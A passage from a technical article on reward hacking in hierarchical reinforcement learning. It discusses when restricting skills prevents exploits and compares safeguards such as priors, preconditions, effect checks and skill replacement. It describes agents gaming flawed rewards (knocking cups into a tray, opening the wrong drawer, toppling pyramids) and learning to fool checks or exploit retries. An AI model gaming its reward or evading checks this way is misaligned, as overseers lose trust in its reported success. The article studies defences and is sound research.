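Removing the push skill from the cup library also removes the exploit. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, developed a theory of when restricting an agent's policies can help in this way. Let J<sub>1</sub> be the expected value of the true reward and J<sub>2</sub> that of a proxy, the reward used in training. The pair is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains π and π′ such that

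$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

The proxy ranks a worse policy above a better one. Two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order, and a reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same value.

Their first theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy together with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to it. One example is the set of all policies whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. On such a set, if two non-trivial rewards are unhackable, they must be equivalent. If a proxy ranks policies even slightly differently from the true reward, switching from one policy to another can therefore raise the proxy while lowering the true reward.

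A non-trivial unhackable proxy is more likely to exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of Skalse and colleagues' second theorem. For any true reward and almost any finite set of policies, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The exception is a set of policies whose visit counts all lie on one line. A policy's visit counts are the expected number of times it takes each action in each state.

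A library with a few skills might seem to provide such a finite set, but a high-level policy usually randomises its choices while it trains. In this invented example, three fixed plans are available:

| Plan | True value | Measured value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0.5 |

The measured reward gives B and C the same value, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A policy that follows A in 45% of episodes and C in the other 55% has a true value of 0.45 and a measured value of 0.725. This policy is worse than plan B but gets a higher measured reward, so allowing such mixtures makes the pair of true and measured rewards hackable.

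Requiring the policy to be nearly deterministic, for example by making it choose one skill at least 95% of the time in every state, doesn't restore the guarantee, because the permitted policies still contain an open set. Even for a finite set of policies, the theorem shows only that a safe proxy exists, and the designer may not have chosen it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory to agents that exploit errors in a learned model of their environment, but offers no such guarantee for finite sets in that setting.

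The practical case for a small library doesn't depend on that guarantee. If no sequence of skill calls produces the exploit, the high-level policy can't learn it. Peng and colleagues observed that their frozen controller largely stopped policies from fooling a fixed motion discriminator, which fits this account, though they didn't measure the effect.

Some older experiments also suggest that limiting an agent's control can limit its exploits. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on nine flawed proxies across four environments. The true reward fell in five cases, and in four cases behaviour changed suddenly as the models grew. Pan and colleagues also varied action resolution, which is how finely an agent can control its actions, and found that more capable agents often earned more proxy reward and less true reward.

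Choosing among a few skills gives only coarse control, which may prevent exploits that need fine adjustment. It doesn't prevent exploits that need only a single call, as with the push. The experiments also varied the resolution of ordinary actions and didn't use libraries of frozen skills.

### Using skills to avoid a reward loop

Pretrained skills can also lead an agent away from an exploit that a flat policy would find. *Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning using Pretraining with Logical Options* (Ye, Chau and colleagues, 2026) studied Atari games in which easy points distract agents from the main goal. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a joey, but trained agents tend to stay in a corner and punch enemies for points.

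Ye and colleagues trained skills such as climbing, punching enemies and avoiding coconuts in modified versions of the game, then froze the skills. A manager used logical rules to choose among them. During pretraining, a gating module combined the manager's actions with those of an ordinary neural network, which learned from the resulting play. The network could then continue training without the rules or skills.

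They compared several versions by score and by how often they reached the third floor:

| Agent | Average score | Reached the third floor |
|---|---|---|
| Flat policy | 14,592 | 0% |
| Neural manager | 10,601 | 0% |
| Rule-based manager | 2,238 | 30% |
| Rule-based manager combined with a neural network | 5,351 | 60% |

The exploit did not require skills, since the flat policy found it without any and earned more from it than the neural manager did. Ye and colleagues describe the neural manager only briefly. If it chose among the same frozen skills as the rule-based manager, it could have taken the intended route, because the rule-based manager sometimes reached the third floor. But the punching skill's reward was 1 point whenever a punch scored and −1 for a lost life, so a manager trained on the game's score could do well by calling that skill repeatedly. The skill would have been working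 as intended, and the fault would lie in using the score as the manager's reward.

DQN, a flat method based on Q-learning, averaged 14,822 points with ordinary training and never reached the second floor. After pretraining on play generated by the rule-based manager, it averaged 114,665 points and reached the fourth floor in every run. A flat network could therefore earn nearly eight times as much reward by climbing, but ordinary training hadn't found a way to do it.

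Climbing didn't always raise the score. C51, another flat method, also reached the fourth floor in every run after pretraining, but its average score fell from 13,854 to 8,193, so a developer who looked only at the score would have preferred the agent that stayed in the corner.

Human knowledge of the goal deserves much of the credit, because domain experts supplied the rewards for the skills and the rules determined when the manager used each one. Ye and colleagues warn that badly designed rules could lead an agent down a flawed path that is hard to undo with later training. In Seaquest, a submarine game with a similar trap, pretraining gave no clear benefit.

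### The same policy, frozen and retrained

The drawer experiments come closest to directly comparing frozen and trainable low-level behaviour. Luo and colleagues trained the same diffusion policy against Robometer in two ways. In one, the policy stayed frozen while a selector chose its noise, and the robot learned to open the wrong drawer in most executions. In the other, PPO retrained all 252 million parameters of the network that generates the robot's actions, in five runs of 5,040 episodes each.

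Full retraining had a much milder effect. Successes rose from 23.0% to 31.4%, and wrong-drawer failures rose from 16.6% to 20.4%. Luo and colleagues compared the robot's behaviour before and after training in 2,560 matched executions and found that 302 ordinary failures became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Few executions switched between success and the wrong drawer, and the numbers in each direction were roughly equal.

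The selectors may have done more damage than full retraining because they optimised the learned reward further, rather than because they kept the policy frozen. Full retraining raised the average Robometer score by 0.061, while the selectors raised it by between 0.31 and 0.49, five to eight times as much. As the drawer calculations showed, a flawed reward can increase successes under weak optimisation but reduce them under strong optimisation. In the retraining runs, wrong-drawer failures were still rising at the last checkpoint.

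The distance each policy moved from its starting point doesn't explain why the selectors gained more score. Luo and colleagues measured this distance as a KL divergence, in nats. The selectors moved 2.07 nats on average, equivalent to choosing with equal probability among about three of the 24 noise sequences. The retrained policies moved 2.15 nats per decision, or about 160 nats over the 75 decisions in an episode, yet their scores rose much less. Presumably much of that movement altered details of the robot's actions that had little effect on Robometer's score.

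When the reward correctly measured completion, the selectors also did much better than fully retrained policies. The two GRPO selectors succeeded in 84% and 91% of test executions, compared with about 36% to 42% for the retrained policies. This supports the argument about exploration. Each noise sequence commits the robot to a broad course of behaviour, and with only 24 to choose from, a selector can quickly find whichever one earns the most reward.

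Luo and colleagues also made a fairer comparison by calculation. They took 512 executions of the initial policy and gave more weight to the high-scoring ones, just enough to raise the average score by 0.061. This approximates a selector that can only choose among existing behaviours and stops at the same score as full retraining. The calculation predicted increases of 4.1 points in successes and 3.9 points in wrong-drawer failures, while the measured increases with full retraining were 8.4 and 3.8. This suggests that, at the same score, the frozen policy would open the wrong drawer about as often as the retrained one but succeed less often, perhaps because retraining can also improve the robot's movements. Luo and colleagues didn't train a selector that stopped at that score, so the prediction is untested.

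## Changing the skills or limiting how they are used

A better reward reduces the return that the high-level policy gets from an exploit. Engineers can also leave the reward unchanged and either train the low-level skills further on the new task or restrict how the high-level policy calls them.

### Letting the skills adapt

In 2019, two groups argued that frozen skills were limiting hierarchical methods. Engineers usually train skills on a stand-in reward, such as the swimmer's reward for speed, and the resulting motions may not suit a later task. But skills are hard to train with a sparse task reward. If a robot reaches its goal after thirty skill calls, the reward doesn't indicate which joint movements in the fourth call helped.

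Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, took the missing guidance from the high-level policy's own value estimates. Suppose the policy calls a skill in state s, and the skill runs for k steps, collects task reward r and ends in state s′. The skill then earns this reward at each of the k steps:

$$\frac{1}{k}\left[\,r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)\,\right]$$

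The term in brackets estimates the call's advantage, or how much better it turned out than the policy's average from state s. A skill that takes 10 steps to move a robot from a state with value 0.3 to one with value 0.5 gets about 0.02 per step.

The method, called HAAR, starts from pretrained skills and repeats four steps:

1. It runs both layers together and records what happens.
2. It replaces the task reward in the skills' records with the advantage reward.
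3. It trains the high-level policy on the task reward and the skills on the advantage reward.
4. It shortens the skills slightly, down to a set minimum.

In a maze for the Ant robot, the skills shrank from 100 steps to 10. Long skills speed up exploration early on, and short ones allow finer control later.

HAAR started from the same six skills as the baseline, Florensa and colleagues' method, which keeps them frozen. Averaged over five runs, HAAR learned faster and performed better by the end of training on all three tasks. In the swimmer's maze, it succeeded almost every time after fewer than 200 rounds of training. In the Ant maze, one skill learned to turn right and another to go forward, and the robot relied on those two. However, HAAR needs fresh experience for every update, so complex environments require a lot of it, and its results depend heavily on the initial skills.

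Li, Tang and colleagues also prove that improving the skills on this reward improves the whole system's return, if one layer stays fixed while the other trains and the discount factors are close to 1. Like the interruption theorem, this proof concerns measured return, so it does not rule out exploits. Suppose the robot in the cup example chooses pushing and the intended chain equally often, which makes standing at the ledge worth 0.638. A push that sets off the tray sensor is worth 0.362 more than this, so training makes the push skill better at knocking cups into the tray. The grasp skill improves too, because a successful grasp leads to a state worth 0.72, which is also more than 0.638. Adapting the skills removes the exploit only if the intended chain ends up worth more than the improved push.

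The second group trained both layers directly on the task reward. *Sub-Policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Florensa and colleagues, 2019) presents one such method, HiPPO. In one test, simulated robots had to collect apples and avoid bombs, with a penalty for moving fast. Their skills had been pretrained with a reward for moving as far as possible. A high-level policy with frozen skills learned as quickly as HiPPO at first, but HiPPO, which could keep training the skills, reached a higher final return. This is a good argument for adapting skills when a designer can express an objection to their behavior as a penalty.

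HiPPO also draws each skill's duration at random from a fixed range just before calling the skill, so neither layer controls it. This would weaken the exploit in which a robot stopped its push at step 13, while the cube was briefly on the marked square. If durations from 10 to 20 steps were equally likely, only three of the eleven would end the push with the cube on the square. The exploit's value would fall from 1 to 0.27, but a policy with no better option would still learn it.

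Li, Florensa and colleagues introduced random durations mainly to make skills more robust. When they changed the robots' mass, friction, joint damping and inertia without retraining, policies with random durations lost a smaller share of their return than policies with fixed durations in six of eight tests. But before any change, the Ant's return was lower with random durations (3.22) than with fixed ones (3.84).

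More recent evidence shows that adapting a skill can also go badly. Mattes, Abdeldayem and colleagues (2026), in *Object Count Generalization Is an Interface Problem*, started with a skill that moves a single cube to a goal and tried to build structures from many cubes. Their own method, WAVE, keeps the skill frozen. One learned policy picks the next cube, and another, the warping policy, applies a multiplier and an offset to each of the 55 numbers that go into or come out of the skill. The table gives success rates for building stacks three cubes high, after training with at most seven cubes:

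| Method | 2 cubes | 3 cubes | 6 cubes | 30 cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen skill with warping | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48% |
| Frozen skill alone | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned skill | 64% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

The fine-tuned skill in the table was trained with a penalty for departing from the original skill's actions. A version without that penalty never completed an episode. All methods had the same training budget, so fine-tuning might do better with more training.

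### Skills that outgrow their labels

The task reward does not require a skill to keep performing the behavior it is named for as it adapts. The cup robot's grasp skill, for example, could learn to nudge the cup off the ledge while the log still recorded each call as a grasp. An engineer reading the log would miss the change, and a safety rule that forbids only push calls near an edge would not block the nudge.

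Li, Tang and colleagues acknowledge earlier findings that joint training can make the high-level policy's choices meaningless or let one skill take over. HAAR's skills receive only the robot's joint readings and no direct information about walls or goals, which keeps them fairly general. Two of the adapted skills still did recognisable things, and the skills sped up learning in two new mazes. However, none of these skills had a label, such as "grasp", that its behaviour had to match.

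A frozen skill's behavior can also stop matching its label if the high-level policy can edit the skill's output. In WAVE, the warping policy can multiply one of the skill's output values by zero and set that value itself. The frozen skill never lets go of a cube, so the warping policy overrides it to release one. Mattes and colleagues note that their theoretical guarantees don't cover such overrides.

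Changing a skill also changes what the high-level policy's actions do while that policy is still learning. Klissarov and colleagues explain that the problem extends to learned termination conditions and initiation sets, because each component is usually defined in terms of the others. The problem isn't always serious. In the Ant maze, HAAR learned about twice as fast when it updated both layers from the same experience as when it alternated between them, and it reached the same final success rate.

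Other methods limit the movement. Henaff and colleagues make each skill's training depend less on the high-level policy and the other skills. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) uses a lower layer that requires no learning and enforces the safety constraints, so the high-level policy doesn't have to learn them.

*S3* (2026) instead rewards the high-level policy for choosing subgoals that the lower layer can carry out predictably. That would help with unreliable skills, but it wouldn't stop the cup robot, because pushing is what the robot does most reliably.

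### Penalising unusual calls

Another approach keeps the skills frozen and discourages the high-level policy from using them in ways that were rare in the training data. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Learned Skill Priors* (Pertsch, Lee and Lim, 2020) presented an early version to help exploration. The method learns a skill prior from recorded behaviour, which estimates how likely each skill is in the current state. For example, if a robot is holding a kettle's handle, the prior should favour picking the kettle up over sweeping.

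*Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* applies the idea to both the choice of skill and the moment it ends. Write k<sub>t</sub> for the skill in use and β<sub>t</sub> for whether the policy switches skills at time t. With the policy's inputs left out, the objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\alpha_1 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(k_t)\,\|\,p(k_t)\big)-\alpha_2 D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\beta_t)\,\|\,p(\beta_t)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

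Here π is the policy being trained and p is the prior from demonstrations. The weights α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> on the two KL divergences control the penalties for unusual skills and unusual stopping times.

In the cup example, suppose the prior gives a 1% chance of pushing a cup that stands on a ledge and a 99% chance of starting the intended chain. If training starts from the prior, as in *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference*, the robot at first earns a reward by pushing in only 0.7% of episodes. It earns one through the chain in about 57% of episodes if the prior also favours the right later calls. The policy therefore practises the exploit much less early in training than it would if it started with random choices.

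But a successful push still pays 1. Ignoring penalties on later calls, the best policy is the same exponential tilt as in the drawer experiments, with weights of e<sup>Q/α</sup> for an option of value Q. With values of 0.7 for pushing and 0.576 for the chain, the results are:

| Price of departing from the prior | Share of episodes that start with a push |
|---|---|
| α = 0.1 | 3% |
| α = 0.05 | 11% |
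| α = 0.02 | 83% |

Changing the skills also changes the result. If the gripper wore down until the chain was worth only 0.3, a retrained policy would push in 36% of episodes even at α = 0.1.

A large penalty has a drawback, because it applies to every unusual call. At α = 0.05, the penalty for always making a call that the prior gives a 1% chance is about 0.23. A legitimate new solution that needs five such calls would incur a penalty of 1.15, more than the entire task reward. The penalty can therefore rule out a long, legitimate solution while an exploit that needs only one such call still earns a net reward.

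Pertsch and colleagues set a target for the divergence, and training raises the penalty weight α when the policy exceeds that target. If the divergence at the ledge were strictly limited to 1 nat, the robot could push in at most about 36% of episodes, however much reward it got for pushing. But their algorithm adjusts a single α for all states, so a policy that follows the prior almost everywhere could still depart from it sharply at the ledge.

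Experiments show that both methods help with learning, but not that they prevent exploits. In a large maze with a sparse reward, only the agent with the skill prior reached the goal. Without the prior, a high-level policy using the same kind of learned skills rarely stacked a block. *Language-guided Skill Learning with Temporal Variational Inference* reports better results than the alternatives on five of six long household tasks in the ALFRED simulator, but doesn't isolate the penalty's effect there. A designer who lowers α to allow new solutions may therefore also lose much of the help with exploration.

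The prior can also include the exploit. If the people who recorded the demonstrations sometimes pushed cups into the tray to save time, the penalty would do little to discourage the policy from doing the same.

### Refusing calls that a skill isn't suited to

A precondition is stricter than a penalty because it blocks a call unless the current state passes a test, much like the initiation set of an option. For the cup robot, the push skill could require at least 10 cm of clear surface beyond the object. That would block the push at the ledge, reduce its value to zero and leave the intended chain as the best choice. Grasp could require a standing cup within reach, and place a cup in the gripper.

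The test has to work for every skill that offers a shortcut. Engineers might give grasp, carry and place strict preconditions but leave push without one because it works almost anywhere. Each wrongly refused grasp would then lower the value of the intended grasp, carry and place sequence and make the high-level policy more likely to choose pushing instead.

Retries can also defeat a good test. Suppose the edge detector wrongly allows a push 10% of the time, with independent errors, and a refused call carries no penalty. The robot then has a 0.88 probability of getting permission at least once in twenty tries. This makes the push worth 0.615, which again beats the chain's 0.576. Engineers could prevent this by keeping a refusal in force until the scene changes.

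The WAVE experiments give some idea of how preconditions affect ordinary performance. In several comparisons, a scripted rule picked the nearest cube whose goal was achievable, so it never picked a cube that had to go on top of one not yet in place. The unchanged skill still failed every three-cube episode, because it had learned in a scene with one cube and the extra cubes were unfamiliar even when the goal was achievable.

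WAVE normally uses a softer rule, which learns from past attempts how likely each cube is to reach its goal and makes unlikely ones less attractive without forbidding them. Mattes and colleagues compared this with the scripted rule, keeping the warping policy in both cases. Averaged over cube counts beyond those in training, the scripted rule did better on squares (97% compared with 87%), worse on pyramids (19% compared with 47%) and about the same on stacks. A hard precondition can greatly reduce what a policy has to learn, but it doesn't by itself provide a workable order. When the robot chose randomly among achievable cubes, it never completed a stacking or pyramid episode with five or more cubes.

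### Checking what each call did

Preconditions can't catch every bad call, so engineers can also check each skill's effect after it runs, using a measurement that doesn't feed into the reward. After a push, a camera could check that the object is still on the surface where it started. After a place, it could check that the cup is upright in the tray and the gripper is empty.

If engineers only log the check results, the robot keeps pushing, but they can see that a policy with a reward of 0.7 fails the push check every time. If a failed check cancels the reward, training stops favouring the push, but the reward now depends on the camera, and the policy can learn to fool it. Engineers would then need another measurement that doesn't affect the reward.

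Here is how the safeguards would change the cup example if one fallen cup in ten landed upright and intact in the tray:

| Safeguard | Value of pushing | Value of the chain | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.576 | pushing |
| No pushing near an edge | 0 | 0.576 | the chain |
| The same rule, with 10% errors and twenty free tries | 0.615 | 0.576 | pushing |
| Effect checks that only write to a log | 0.70 | 0.576 | pushing, visibly |
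| No reward unless the cup is upright and intact | 0.07 | 0.576 | the chain |
| No reward after any failed effect check | 0 | 0.576 | the chain |

Mattes and colleagues tested trained policies with a stricter success check that was not used in training. Their reward and original success test accept a structure as soon as every cube is in position, even if the gripper is still holding the last cube. For the stricter check, a scripted routine opened the gripper and lifted it away, and they repeated the test two seconds later.

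| Structure | Cubes | Passed the ordinary test | Still in place after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacks of three | 7 | 97% | 93% |
| Stacks of three | 30 | 45% | 38% |
| Stacks of six | 7 | 99% | 81% |
| Stacks of six | 15 | 86% | 41% |

Most shorter stacks survived, so the ordinary test was reasonably accurate for them. For stacks of six with fifteen cubes, the success rate on that test was more than double the rate at which stacks survived. The scripted release caused some of the failures, since about a tenth of episodes failed after it even with a single cube.

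The timing of a check also matters. In another experiment, half of the cubes had to finish where they started while the robot built a line or a square around them. With twenty cubes, about 98% of episodes passed the test at the end, but during an average episode the robot knocked cubes out of place and put them back about 33 times. A check at the end would come too late to protect fragile objects such as glasses.

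WAVE also provides one of the closest documented matches to the invented side-effect exploits. Mattes and colleagues trained policies to turn a finished pyramid into a square, expecting them to take cubes out of the structure. Instead, the policies knocked the pyramid down and collected the cubes from the floor. This earned full reward because the reward depended only on where the cubes ended up. The skill stayed frozen, but the warping policy could override its actions, so the knocking may not have come from a defect in the skill. The behavior counts as an exploit only if the designer objects to the cubes falling.

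The researchers then trained the policies for another 800 million steps with a rule that ended the episode in failure if a cube that the gripper hadn't yet held fell more than 4 cm. Success at turning a pyramid into a square fell from 87% to 42% with six cubes, and from 59% to 10% with ten. The policies learned to dismantle a pyramid reliably only when it had three cubes. Dismantling a pyramid without making cubes fall was probably so hard because the frozen skill had been trained on cubes standing alone.

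A check can also be inconclusive, for instance when the robot's arm blocks the camera. *Skill2Real* (2026), which runs a robot with fixed skill knowledge, instructs it to record confirmed effects and to report unresolved evidence separately from success and failure. With these instructions, the cup robot would not count a placement as successful when the tray was hidden from view.

### Replacing a skill to test for reliance on its flaws

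Engineers could look for exploits by replacing one skill with a better version and rerunning the trained high-level policy unchanged. This is a proposal, and published experiments have done similar things but have not tested it directly.

Suppose engineers give the cup robot a new push skill that stops before an object reaches an edge. If a policy relies on knocking the cup into the tray, its reward would fall from 0.7 to 0. Replacing the grasp skill would not reveal this reliance, because the policy never calls that skill, so the engineers would have to test each skill in turn.

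A fall in reward doesn't prove that the policy exploited the flaw. A policy that aims ten centimetres high to compensate for a sagging arm will also do badly when it gets an accurate arm. To separate the two cases, engineers could retrain the policy with the new skill. These figures are invented, apart from the values carried over from the cup example:

| Policy and replacement | Old skill | New skill, same policy | New skill, retrained policy |
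|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the cup; gets a careful push | 0.70 | 0 | 0.576 |
| Aims high; gets an accurate arm | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Uses the intended chain; gets a better grasp | 0.576 | 0.684 | 0.684 |

The policy with the accurate arm recovers because the intended route still works. The pushing policy recovers only to 0.576, which suggests that the rest of its earlier reward came from the old flaw. Engineers could also swap in a skill with the same flaw, trained the same way from a different random start. If that lowers the reward just as much, the policy was probably fitted to details of the old skill.

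Even if reward falls and stays low after engineers change a skill, this doesn't prove that the old policy wasn't doing the intended task. They would still need separate evidence of that. The swimmer that turned by pushing against walls might lose reward if a new skill made it slide along them instead, although nobody objected to the original turn. Retraining can also fail for unrelated reasons.

In the closest published test, *SkillMaster* (2026) trained a language-model agent that edits its own bank of skills, then froze the trained policy and restored the original bank. Success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks, fell by 0.3 percentage points. This suggests that the policy depends little on the particular bank, but the agent could still edit its skills during the test and may have recovered what it had lost. The experiment also restored a whole earlier bank instead of improving one flawed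 skill.

*ViSkill* (2026) ran the opposite test, giving two skill libraries to a base model that hadn't trained with them. Both libraries helped, but the one built during joint training helped more, with success rates of 0.41 on the puzzle game Sokoban and 0.39 on FrozenLake, a navigation game. The skills in that library were therefore useful without the policy trained alongside them, though the result doesn't show whether that policy had relied on any flaws in them.

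The WAVE experiments suggest a more precise way to run a replacement test. At every step of 32 episodes, Mattes and colleagues copied the simulator and continued some copies with part of the warping policy switched off. Switching off the policy's control over the skill's output delayed the release and departure phases by 1.05 seconds and the other phases by about 0.3 seconds, which showed that the robot depended on that control most during release and departure. Engineers could likewise copy the simulator just before each skill call and run the old and new skills from the same state.

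The test works only if the replacement skill lacks the flaw. If the engineers' improved push still sent cups over the edge, the reward would stay at 0.7 and the policy would appear sound.
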